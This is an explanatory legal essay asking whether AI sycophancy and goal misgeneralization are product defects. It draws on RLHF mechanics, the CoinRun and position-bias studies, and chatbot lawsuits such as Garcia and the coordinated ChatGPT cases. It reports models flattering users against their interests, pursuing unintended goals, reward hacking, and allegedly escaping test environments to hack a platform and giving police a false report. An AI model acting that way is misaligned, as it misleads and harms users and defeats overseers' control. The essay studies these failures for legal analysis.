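# Are Sycophancy and Goal Misgeneralization Product Defects Under Liability Law?

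## Sycophancy, goal misgeneralization and the law of defective products

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. It developed around physical goods such as vehicles, machinery and medicines. Claimants are now trying to apply it to AI chatbots, whose behaviour is learned from data, and courts have not yet settled how far it reaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes suits alleging that the developers of a character chatbot designed it defectively and failed to warn of its dangers to young users. As of August 2026, most of the health-related AI suits it covers were at an early stage, and none had produced a finding on the merits.

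Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, a chatbot might tell someone that a ruinous business plan is brilliant, or confirm a false belief about a medicine. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model behaves competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training signal was correct on the training cases. A delivery robot trained only in buildings with a ground-floor post room might carry every parcel smoothly to the ground floor of a building whose post room is on the third floor.

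Both failures come out of training, so the legal question needs some account of how training works.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. As *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains, the model learns patterns from examples. Programmers do not write its answers or rules for producing them.

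Developers begin with pre-training. The model receives some text and predicts the next word, then an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights to make the real word slightly more probable. This process is repeated over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" is good at continuing any kind of text, including flattery.

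Developers then tune the base model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers get higher predicted scores. For mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result, an automatic reward can replace the human one. Bengio and colleagues stress that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. A high score from raters is evidence that an answer is helpful, but an unhelpful answer can also score well.

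Finally, the developer adds a chat interface, filters and perhaps web search, and releases the product. Its weights usually stay fixed until the next update. Two customers may get different answers because they typed different things or because the software picks words with some randomness, but the same weights produce both answers.

### How a modest preference for agreement grows

Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites this result as a sign that the ratings themselves contribute to sycophancy. Even a small preference for agreement can lead to sycophancy, because tuning enlarges it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show mathematically how this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), and an invented example shows the size of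 the effect.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up a cold and asks how long to take them. The base model is equally likely to give an answer that goes along with the mistake or one that politely corrects it. When 100 raters compare the two answers, 55 prefer the agreeable one, perhaps because it sounds warmer, and 45 prefer the correction.

In the usual reward model, the probability that raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where *r* is an answer's score. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time, its score is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Idealised tuning multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. This multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β. If the base model is equally likely to agree or not,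 the tuned model agrees 55% of the time when β is 1, which matches the raters' preference. It agrees about 73% of the time when β is 5 and about 88% when β is 10.

The result also depends on how often the base model went along with the mistake. A base model that did so only one time in ten would reach 23% at strength 5 and 45% at strength 10, and one that was nearly certain of the medical facts would hardly change. If the raters had split 55–45 for the correction, the same push at strength 10 would have cut agreement from 50% to 12%. When there are many possible answers, the result depends on the average of the log-odds rather than a simple majority of comparisons, so a few agreeable answers that raters strongly dislike can outweigh many that they mildly prefer.

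Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model draft several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Drafting more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence of how often any particular commercial chatbot flatters, because the study did not test the big developers' own reward models and its questions had checkable answers, unlike most conversations about a marriage or a state of mind.

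Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean this way because they like the answer that feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, which is roughly the position of a customer pressing a thumbs-up button. In 2025, OpenAI blamed a flattering version of its GPT-4o model on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

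### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent (a program that chooses the character's moves) on computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The agent became good at the game. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agent cleared the obstacles just as well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

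The reward had no mistake. The agent earned points only for getting the coin. But on every training level, getting the coin and going right earned the same points, and going right is probably easier to learn. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to head right rather than toward the wall.

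Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. But someone first had to think of moving the coin, and might not have done so from the score alone. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the displaced coin in 59% of levels. The comparison agent got it in 55.5%, so most of the successes were probably coins that happened to lie in the way.

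Newer work extends the idea to language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, picked A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, roughly what guessing would give. The same model trained on shuffled options got 67% right. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still chose A. For the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in about 66% of test items. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct final number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%.

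The habit of choosing option A also affected a choice between a harmful act and honest work. The most susceptible model picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. This test used a single prompt, so it shows little more than how far the habit can extend. Further training on shuffled options removed the habit in some models, but others still favoured A, especially on subjects outside mathematics. The larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut to begin with. All of these models are small by commercial standards, so the percentages should not be applied to a leading chatbot. But a perfect training score cannot show which of two goals a model has learned, and that is true of leading chatbots too.

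Researchers have some hope of predicting how a trained system's goals will generalise. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to seek objects of a given colour and shape, using more than 100 training sequences, and then offered them pairs of objects in combinations they had not trained on. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, and preferences learned in an early stage of training persisted after a later stage with a different target. Commercial models are also trained in several stages, so their early preferences might persist too, but choosing between two objects in a maze is very different from holding a conversation.

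### Reward hacking and plain incapacity

Lawyers and journalists tend to call incapacity, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization all malfunctions, but the differences will matter when someone has to identify what was wrong with the product. A CoinRun agent that falls into the first pit shows incapacity, because it has failed to learn the game. An agent that finds a bug that gives 10 points for jumping on the spot is reward hacking, because it scores well by exploiting a flaw in the training signal. An agent that runs past the coin shows goal misgeneralization, because it has learned to play and its training signal had no flaw. Langosco and colleagues point out that this agent scores badly on the original reward once the coin moves, whereas a reward hacker scores well. Usage is loose, however. Mishra and colleagues put "reward hacking" in their title, although their reward was correct on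 every training example and their introduction describes goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to tell misgeneralization from incapacity. It compares the probability of a sequence of moves τ under a program pursuing some goal, p_agt(τ), with its probability under a program that has no goal, p_dev(τ). A policy has misgeneralized if its reward in the new setting is low and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The test worked in a small grid world, where it gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking to an agent that headed for the target's former location and 0.07 to one that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable for large systems, so experts in a lawsuit over a commercial model would probably have to argue from the model's behaviour and its training records.

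On the account above, sycophancy that grows out of biased ratings is a kind of reward hacking, since the ratings reward agreement. Sycophancy could in principle also arise through goal misgeneralization. If raters had rewarded only accurate answers, and those answers had all happened to please the user, a model might learn to please and keep doing so when the truth was unwelcome. That chatbot could look identical from the outside to one trained on biased ratings.

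### What a claimant must prove

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, which judges have developed case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes "Restatements" that put this law into numbered rules. Courts often adopt these rules but don't have to. Section 402A of the second Restatement, from 1965, made a commercial seller liable for a dangerously defective product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, the vast majority of states have adopted the section.

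That rule is strict liability: liability for harm caused by a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. Negligence, the ordinary basis for an injury claim, does require carelessness, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. California's model jury instructions show how little separates the two on paper. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), which deals with manufacturing defects, the claimant must prove that

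- the defendant made, distributed or sold the product;
- the product had the defect when it left the defendant's possession;
- the claimant suffered harm; and
- the defect was a substantial factor in causing that harm.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* keeps strict liability's requirements of harm and substantial-factor causation, but replaces the defect requirement with the defendant's negligence in designing, making or inspecting the product. A negligence trial therefore focuses on the company's conduct rather than on what it sold, which is the focus under strict liability. There is also a threshold dispute over whether software is a "product" at all.

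Section 2 of the third Restatement, published in 1998, recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. In *Ford v. Ledesma*, a Texas case from 2007, the owner of a nearly new pickup truck said its rear axle had come loose and made him crash; Ford said the crash had knocked the axle loose. A jury awarded him $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the bolt holding the axle deviated from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that without that question, jurors could not distinguish a manufacturing defect from a design defect.

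A design defect is a danger built into every copy of the product that the law judges unacceptable. For example, a stepladder built exactly to its drawing can still be defective if its base is so narrow that it tips under an average adult, and a wider base would have cost very little. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" was available and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative must be feasible and must have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. In California, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a claimant can also show that the product did not perform as safely as ordinary consumers would have expected in foreseeable use or misuse.

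A product has a warning defect when it lacks adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. A drain cleaner that gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach may be made correctly, and there may be no safer formula, but its label must still warn about mixing it with bleach.

Liability is stricter for manufacturing defects than for design or warning defects. The maker's care is irrelevant to a manufacturing defect, but the Restatement's rules on design and warnings refer to foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, which make the maker's choices relevant. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that courts may handle a design claim in a way that resembles a negligence inquiry. Strict liability therefore helps a claimant against an AI developer most in a manufacturing defect claim, the category that fits learned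 behaviour least well.

European law uses a single test for defects instead of separate categories. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) ("the Directive") replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

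### A behaviour that nobody wrote

An engineer can compare a truck bolt or a stepladder with its design drawing and tell whether the fault lies in the manufacturing or the design. No such drawing exists for a chatbot's habit of flattering people. No programmer wrote an instruction to endorse bad plans, just as nobody told the CoinRun agent to ignore coins, and the developer may have wanted the opposite and said so publicly. The chatbot therefore sounds like a product that departs from its intended design.

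The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025) defines a manufacturing defect as a difference from the maker's design or specifications, or from other typical units of the same line. But all users of a given version share one set of weights, so every copy departs from the design in the same way, and there is no sound copy to compare with the faulty one. A danger present in every copy looks like a matter of design. The claimant then has to identify which design choice was wrong. Bengio and colleagues say existing liability rules may fit AI badly in part because outsiders find it hard to trace a harm to a particular choice, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

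A developer can say with some justification that it never chose the behaviour. The CoinRun researchers didn't choose "run to the right" either, but they did choose where to put the coins. A claimant's lawyer would want to know who made the corresponding choice about the ratings and what that person knew at the time.

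## Whether a chatbot or model is a product

A strict liability claim can challenge how a model was trained only if the model is a product. If it is something else, such as a service, the injured person must prove negligence or bring another kind of claim. Careful developers have the most to gain from a ruling that models are not products, because in California a company that took every reasonable precaution could still be liable for a design defect, even though it would not be liable for negligence.

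The third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also includes intangible things such as electricity when people distribute and use them in much the same way as physical goods, but it excludes services. In California the judge decides whether something is a product as a question of law, so a defendant that wins the point early can remove the strict liability claims before any jury hears evidence.

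Chatbots are intangible, so lawyers argue from older cases about other intangible things. In 1985 a California appeal court applied strict liability to a printed flight chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. In 1991 a federal appeal court refused to apply it to a book on wild mushrooms whose readers had eaten the wrong ones. The judges reasoned that the physical book might be a product but the information in it was not. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be more like the chart, but this remark is not binding because the case did not involve software. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, says it is unclear whether strict liability will apply to language models, since courts have typically viewed software as a service.

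### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had begun using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional and famous characters, when he was 14. She alleged that the characters imitated stuttering and typing, and that many insisted they were real people. She also alleged that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, and that his mental health and schoolwork declined. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so Conway's May 2025 order makes no findings about what happened.

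Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway ruled that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

The line is easy to apply to an app that doesn't check its users' ages, because a lawyer can describe the defect without quoting any messages. But Conway's reason for the line is too broad to show where it falls. Everything a chatbot writes exists only because of how somebody built it, just as the bad advice about mushrooms reached its readers only because somebody printed the book. If that were enough to make a claim about the product, no claim would be about ideas and expressions.

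A less noticed part of the order gives more support to treating sycophancy as a product defect. Garcia had also sued Google as the maker of a component, so Conway had to identify what in the component allegedly made the finished app defective. She pointed to "the anthropomorphic nature of the LLM", meaning the language model's human-like manner. Much of that manner consists of words, such as the "Uhm" and the claims to be a real person. If a human-like way of talking can be a defect in a component, a flattering way of talking probably can be too. But this is an inference from one trial judge's preliminary order, which no higher court will review because Garcia and the defendants settled in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal.

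### Social media platforms

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court had reached the opposite conclusion in October 2023. *Social Media Cases* (2023) involved a large group of suits by young people who said that Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube had addicted them. Kuhl threw out all four product liability claims and let an ordinary negligence claim continue.

Kuhl began with the history of strict product liability, which judges created because mass production had separated makers from buyers. A buyer often had no contract with the manufacturer, could not inspect the manufacturing process, and could rarely prove carelessness. People who buy services usually deal directly with the provider, who shapes the service to their needs. Kuhl thought the platforms were more like service providers because their algorithms analyzed each user and tailored what that user saw, whereas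 every pilot who bought the faulty chart got one with the same error.

She also doubted that a jury could apply the design tests. People expect a lawn mower to cut grass without injuring their feet, but they use a social media app for different purposes. A grandmother may open it to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business opens it to find customers. Without a single agreed function, there is no ordinary expectation against which a jury could judge the app, and it is hard to say which benefits the jury should weigh against the risks.

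Her last reason was that product liability deals well with dangers the maker failed to foresee, but these families alleged that the companies had deliberately built apps that kept children scrolling. In Kuhl's words, the harmful interactions were "features", not "bugs". She thought negligence law, which examines conduct, suited that accusation better.

Trial judges in California do not bind one another. A few weeks later, in a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge let passengers' lawyers plead that the Uber app was a product without yet having to prove it. In the same month Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling similar social media suits in federal court, declined to treat whole platforms as products and examined each challenged function separately, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability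 Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A parental control or an age check closely resembles a feature of a physical good, such as a child-resistant cap, while a function that mainly delivers ideas has no close physical equivalent.

The Los Angeles cases continued after the plaintiffs lost their product claims. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of these cases to reach a verdict. State attorneys general settled with Meta in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), and in October eight of them sued OpenAI with many similar accusations. The verdict and the settlement show that companies can pay for harmful software without anyone deciding that it is a product.

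### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The same question is unresolved in the largest group of chatbot injury suits. In November 2025 lawyers for several families and users asked California's courts to handle their cases against OpenAI together. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026, in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which joined twelve suits as proceeding JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine, who brought one of the best-known suits, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a murdered woman, opposed it. A defendant would normally raise product status in a challenge to the complaint, but Murphy halted all such challenges until a coordination judge took over.

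That job went to Judge Ethan Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed lawyers in August to lead the claimants' side. By then the litigation also named Microsoft as a defendant. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

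OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, the National Law Review notes. In Florida, where it faces suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Kuhl's reasoning would support most of OpenAI's argument, because ChatGPT is intangible, its users deal with OpenAI directly, and every conversation is different. ChatGPT also has even more uses than a social media site, from help with a tax form to a conversation about a divorce.

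The families' petition describes a mass-market product. It cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users and says that all the cases involve the same product, "and even version". The defects it lists include human-like mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Raine's suit alleges that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

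The words "Product Liability" in the proceeding's name will not help the plaintiffs. The social media claimants pointed out that the companies called their platforms "products" in business settings, and Judge Kuhl answered that a company's vocabulary does not decide whether something is a product. By the same logic, OpenAI cannot make ChatGPT a service by calling it one.

The families have the better argument on uniformity, at least for sycophancy. All users of a version share the same weights, so a learned preference for agreement reaches all of them, just as the high ground missing from the flight chart was missing for everyone who used it. The memory feature weakens their argument because it tailors the product more to each user, which makes it more like the services Kuhl had in mind.

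Kuhl's point about bugs and features is more awkward for claimants. If sycophancy emerged from biased ratings and OpenAI did not want it, it looks like the kind of unforeseen defect for which judges created product liability. But the families say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency. That accusation may move a jury more, but the more deliberate the design, the more the case resembles the social media suits that Kuhl treated as negligence cases. Claimants can plead both versions and have an obvious reason to.

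### Free speech and Section 230

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the developer has two further defences, and both depend on what exactly the claimant is complaining about.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops government from restricting speech because of its message, and this limit also applies to courts awarding damages. In 1988 a California appeal court threw out a claim that a song's lyrics had led a listener to suicide, because nobody had meant the recording to cause that result. But in 1975 the state's supreme court had held a radio station liable for a death after its contest led listeners to race through city streets. The court said the Amendment does not permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

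Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. A chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, but Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. However, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She wrote that the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

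The free-speech organisation FIRE urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that leaving the question open would itself discourage expression. FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". Conway refused permission for the early appeal in July 2025.

FIRE has a point that if the right belongs to listeners, it is odd to make it depend on whether a human wrote the words, since a reader can learn from a paragraph or be moved by it either way. But calling the output speech would not settle the case. Unlike a song, which reaches everyone in the same form, a chatbot answers one person about that person's own situation and can go on for months, which makes it more like the radio station urging on its listeners. Developers would reply that the station's staff chose to run that contest, while nobody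 at OpenAI chose a particular reply.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", so a forum is generally not liable for what its members post. But the statute does not protect a company's own speech, and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even partly, for creating or developing the information.

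Section 230 is a weak defence for sentences a chatbot writes itself. A developer could argue that other people wrote the training text, or that the user supplied the false belief and the model only repeated it. The second argument is stronger in a sycophancy case, but it doesn't account for what the model adds. If a user writes that the neighbours are poisoning the water and the chatbot calls this a perceptive conclusion, the claimant is complaining about the endorsement, which came from the model. Section 230 should matter more when a chatbot with web search passes on text from someone else's page.

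### Is sycophancy a feature or a message?

Sycophancy is hard to classify under both Conway's line and the free-speech defence. Because it reaches the user only as words, a developer can argue that a complaint about it is a complaint about ideas, but a claimant can argue that sycophancy is a property of the machine that generates the words.

The way researchers measure sycophancy gives the claimant's version decent support. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether antibiotics cure colds, and one mentions believing that they do while the other mentions believing that they don't. The medical facts are the same for both, so the substance of the answer should be too, but a sycophantic model agrees with each of them. The fault is that the answer changes with the user's opinion, whatever the subject. An engineer can measure this over thousands of questions without objecting to any particular idea.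 Described this way, sycophancy resembles a fault in a bathroom scale that makes it show a lower number to people who hope to have lost weight.

The developer's best answer is that people are hurt after reading a specific opinion, such as that their plan is sound or their suspicion justified, and not by a statistical tendency. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI has so far failed to stop a federal suit over a murder and suicide. The claimants say that ChatGPT validated a man's belief that his mother was spying on him, and a jury could hardly assess that claim without reading what ChatGPT told him. The developer can add that warmth and support are a style, like that of an advice columnist who always takes the reader's side, and nobody thinks a reader can sue such a columnist for a defective product.

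The remedy may be a better guide than the injury to whether a claim is about content or design. If the developer could avoid liability only by stopping the model from expressing some opinion, the claim would be about content. If the developer could avoid it by changing how it collects ratings, or by testing whether answers shift with the user's stated beliefs, the claim would be about design, even though the model's words would change as a result. Most sycophancy claims could be framed as design claims, but some could not. For example, a complaint that a chatbot should have argued against a user's religious or political convictions would require a court to decide which convictions deserve agreement, and First Amendment protection is strongest there.

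Sycophancy can count as a feature of the app when a claimant pleads it as a general tendency and traces it to training. A claimant who pleads only a handful of terrible messages risks having them compared to the mushroom book. No appeal court has endorsed this distinction, and the closest approach in the rulings so far is Gonzalez Rogers's examination of each function separately.

### Agents that act

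An AI agent carries out tasks, such as moving files, placing orders or changing server settings, as well as answering questions. Its commands are technically text, but an agent that deletes a company's customer records has not expressed an idea to anyone, so the First Amendment gives its developer little protection. Section 230 gives little either, because a claim over the deletion does not treat the developer as the publisher of a third party's words. Claims over goal misgeneralization in an agent therefore face fewer speech objections than claims over sycophancy. When a bookkeeping agent competently pays the wrong suppliers, the failure is much like that of a machine that cuts in the wrong place.

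Two of Kuhl's other objections are also weaker for agents. A company that sells a bookkeeping agent has told its customers what the agent is for, so a jury can judge whether it did that job safely. Kuhl left services outside strict liability partly because customers know their providers, but an agent may harm a bystander who never dealt with the developer. The owner of a server damaged by somebody else's agent is in the same position as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes.

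Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that an AI model gave Philadelphia police a false report. A false report is both an act and a statement, so the speech problem can arise even with agents. The groups ask for a court order under California's law against unfair business practices, which does not require the claim to involve a product.

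Product liability might not have applied to the July incident anyway. The Restatement covers things "distributed commercially", and a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it has not been sold to anyone. A victim could still sue for negligence, but would probably struggle to win a strict product liability claim, even in a state that treats all software as a product.

In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states refused to treat an AI agent as a wrongdoer in its own right. It ruled that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, according to an article on Techdirt's *negligence* page. The article notes that it is hard to work out which person. The ruling does not concern product liability, but it fits the view that an agent is a tool for which some person or company must answer.

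### Europe's definition and a proposal in Congress

European Union legislation has settled most of what American judges are still debating. Article 4 of the Directive defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes electricity and software. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, mention AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. They also count software as a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a software-based service would therefore not take it outside the Directive. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied without any commercial activity.

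The recitals also exclude information. The contents of an e-book or a media file are not a product, and neither is mere source code. A developer can therefore make a narrower version of the American argument by saying that a chatbot's answer is information. A 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, under the old directive, offers some support. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was not an inherent characteristic of the printed paper.

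Unlike a newspaper, which is the same physical object whatever advice it prints, a chatbot is software whose function is to produce answers, and its tendency to flatter is a characteristic of that software. This difference should usually matter, and European courts will probably treat a general tendency as part of the product. It is less certain that they would treat a single wrong answer that way. If the behavior does count as part of the product, a claimant must still prove a defect.

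In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would similarly classify AI systems as products. It would let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. In those cases, courts would no longer have to decide whether an AI system is a product or a service, so claimants would not depend on how a particular state or judge answers that question. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

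Even if the Act passes, it could not remove the free-speech defence, because Congress cannot override the Constitution by statute. Developers could concede that a chatbot is a product and still argue that a jury was punishing an opinion.

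## Manufacturing defects and the developer's intended design

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, a manufacturing defect is the best kind of defect for an injured user to prove. Under section 2(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (reprinted by CALI), a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", however much care the maker took in preparing and marketing it.

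The usual reason for this strictness is that even a well-run factory lets a few bad units through, and the manufacturer can spread the cost of the injuries over all its sales. Sycophancy and goal misgeneralization resemble those bad units in one respect, since they occur even when developers carefully try to avoid them. But a language model's intended design is not obvious. In *Ford v. Ledesma* the jury needed Ford's specifications for one bolt. An AI developer has at least three things that might serve the same purpose: the released weights, the plan for training them, and the behavioural specification (the developer's published statement of how the model should act).

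### The weights and the training plan

A developer would like the court to treat the released weights as the design. Training would then count as design work, like a drug company's work on a formula, and manufacturing would just mean copying the finished file onto servers. Copying rarely goes wrong, but if a hardware fault corrupted the file on one server and only that server's users got dangerous answers, the corrupted copy would clearly have a manufacturing defect. A chatbot that flatters everyone would not have a manufacturing defect on this view, because every copy matches the released weights.

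But nobody intended those particular weights. Engineers draw an axle before anyone makes it, whereas a developer learns the weights only when training ends, and even then cannot spot a tendency to flatter by looking at them. If the intended design is whatever training produces, no model can come out of training with a manufacturing defect. The developer can reply that testing the model and choosing to release it was a form of approval. That reply is fair for behaviour the tests revealed, but much weaker for a goal they could not reveal, such as the CoinRun agent's habit of running right.

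The training plan is a better candidate for the intended design. It covers the data, the reward, the order of the stages and settings such as how strongly to optimize for reward. Engineers decide these things before the run starts, so an expert can later compare the run with the plan. The difficulty for claimants is that both failures can arise in a run that followed its plan exactly. A developer that planned to tune its model on biased ratings, and did so, could get a flattering chatbot without anyone making a mistake. Similarly, the CoinRun researchers trained their agent on exactly the levels they meant to use, and it still learned the wrong goal.

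Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. If a bad trait spreads because the planned pressures favour it, the training run followed the plan and the fault is in the plan itself, which makes it a question of design.

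### The behavioural specification

Developers' published descriptions of the behaviour they want give claimants better material. OpenAI wrote in its Model Spec that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all the time", and that on objective questions the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution that Claude should "avoid being sycophantic or trying to foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where that is not in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, which makes it stronger evidence of intended design than a publicity statement would be.

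A chatbot whose account of the facts shifts with each user's beliefs does not meet these standards. The claimant can add that the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction includes "specifications" as well as design. The instruction is based on *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which the state's supreme court described a defective product as one that differs from the manufacturer's "intended result".

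A plaintiff arguing that goal misgeneralization is a manufacturing defect would hardly need a document describing the developer's intended design. If the intended goal is part of that design, every case of goal misgeneralization departs from it by definition.

But this reasoning would turn nearly every design defect into a manufacturing defect. The maker of a stepladder with too narrow a base also intended it to stay upright. Federal judges in California have rejected such arguments, and Bexis (2025), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, collects many of the rulings. In one, a patient argued that a medical device must have departed from the intended result because its maker had not intended the injuries. The judge answered that the "result" in *Barker* is what comes off the production line, not what later happens to the patient.

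A claimant can respond that the Model Spec is much more precise than a general wish for safety, and that engineers do write performance specifications, such as a rule that a bolt must hold two tonnes. But if every bolt breaks at one tonne, a court still has to find out why. If the factory used the wrong steel, the bolts have a manufacturing defect. If it followed a drawing that made them too thin, they have a design defect. A behavioural specification likewise describes what a model should do without describing how to build one that does it, so a breach doesn't show why the model failed to comply.

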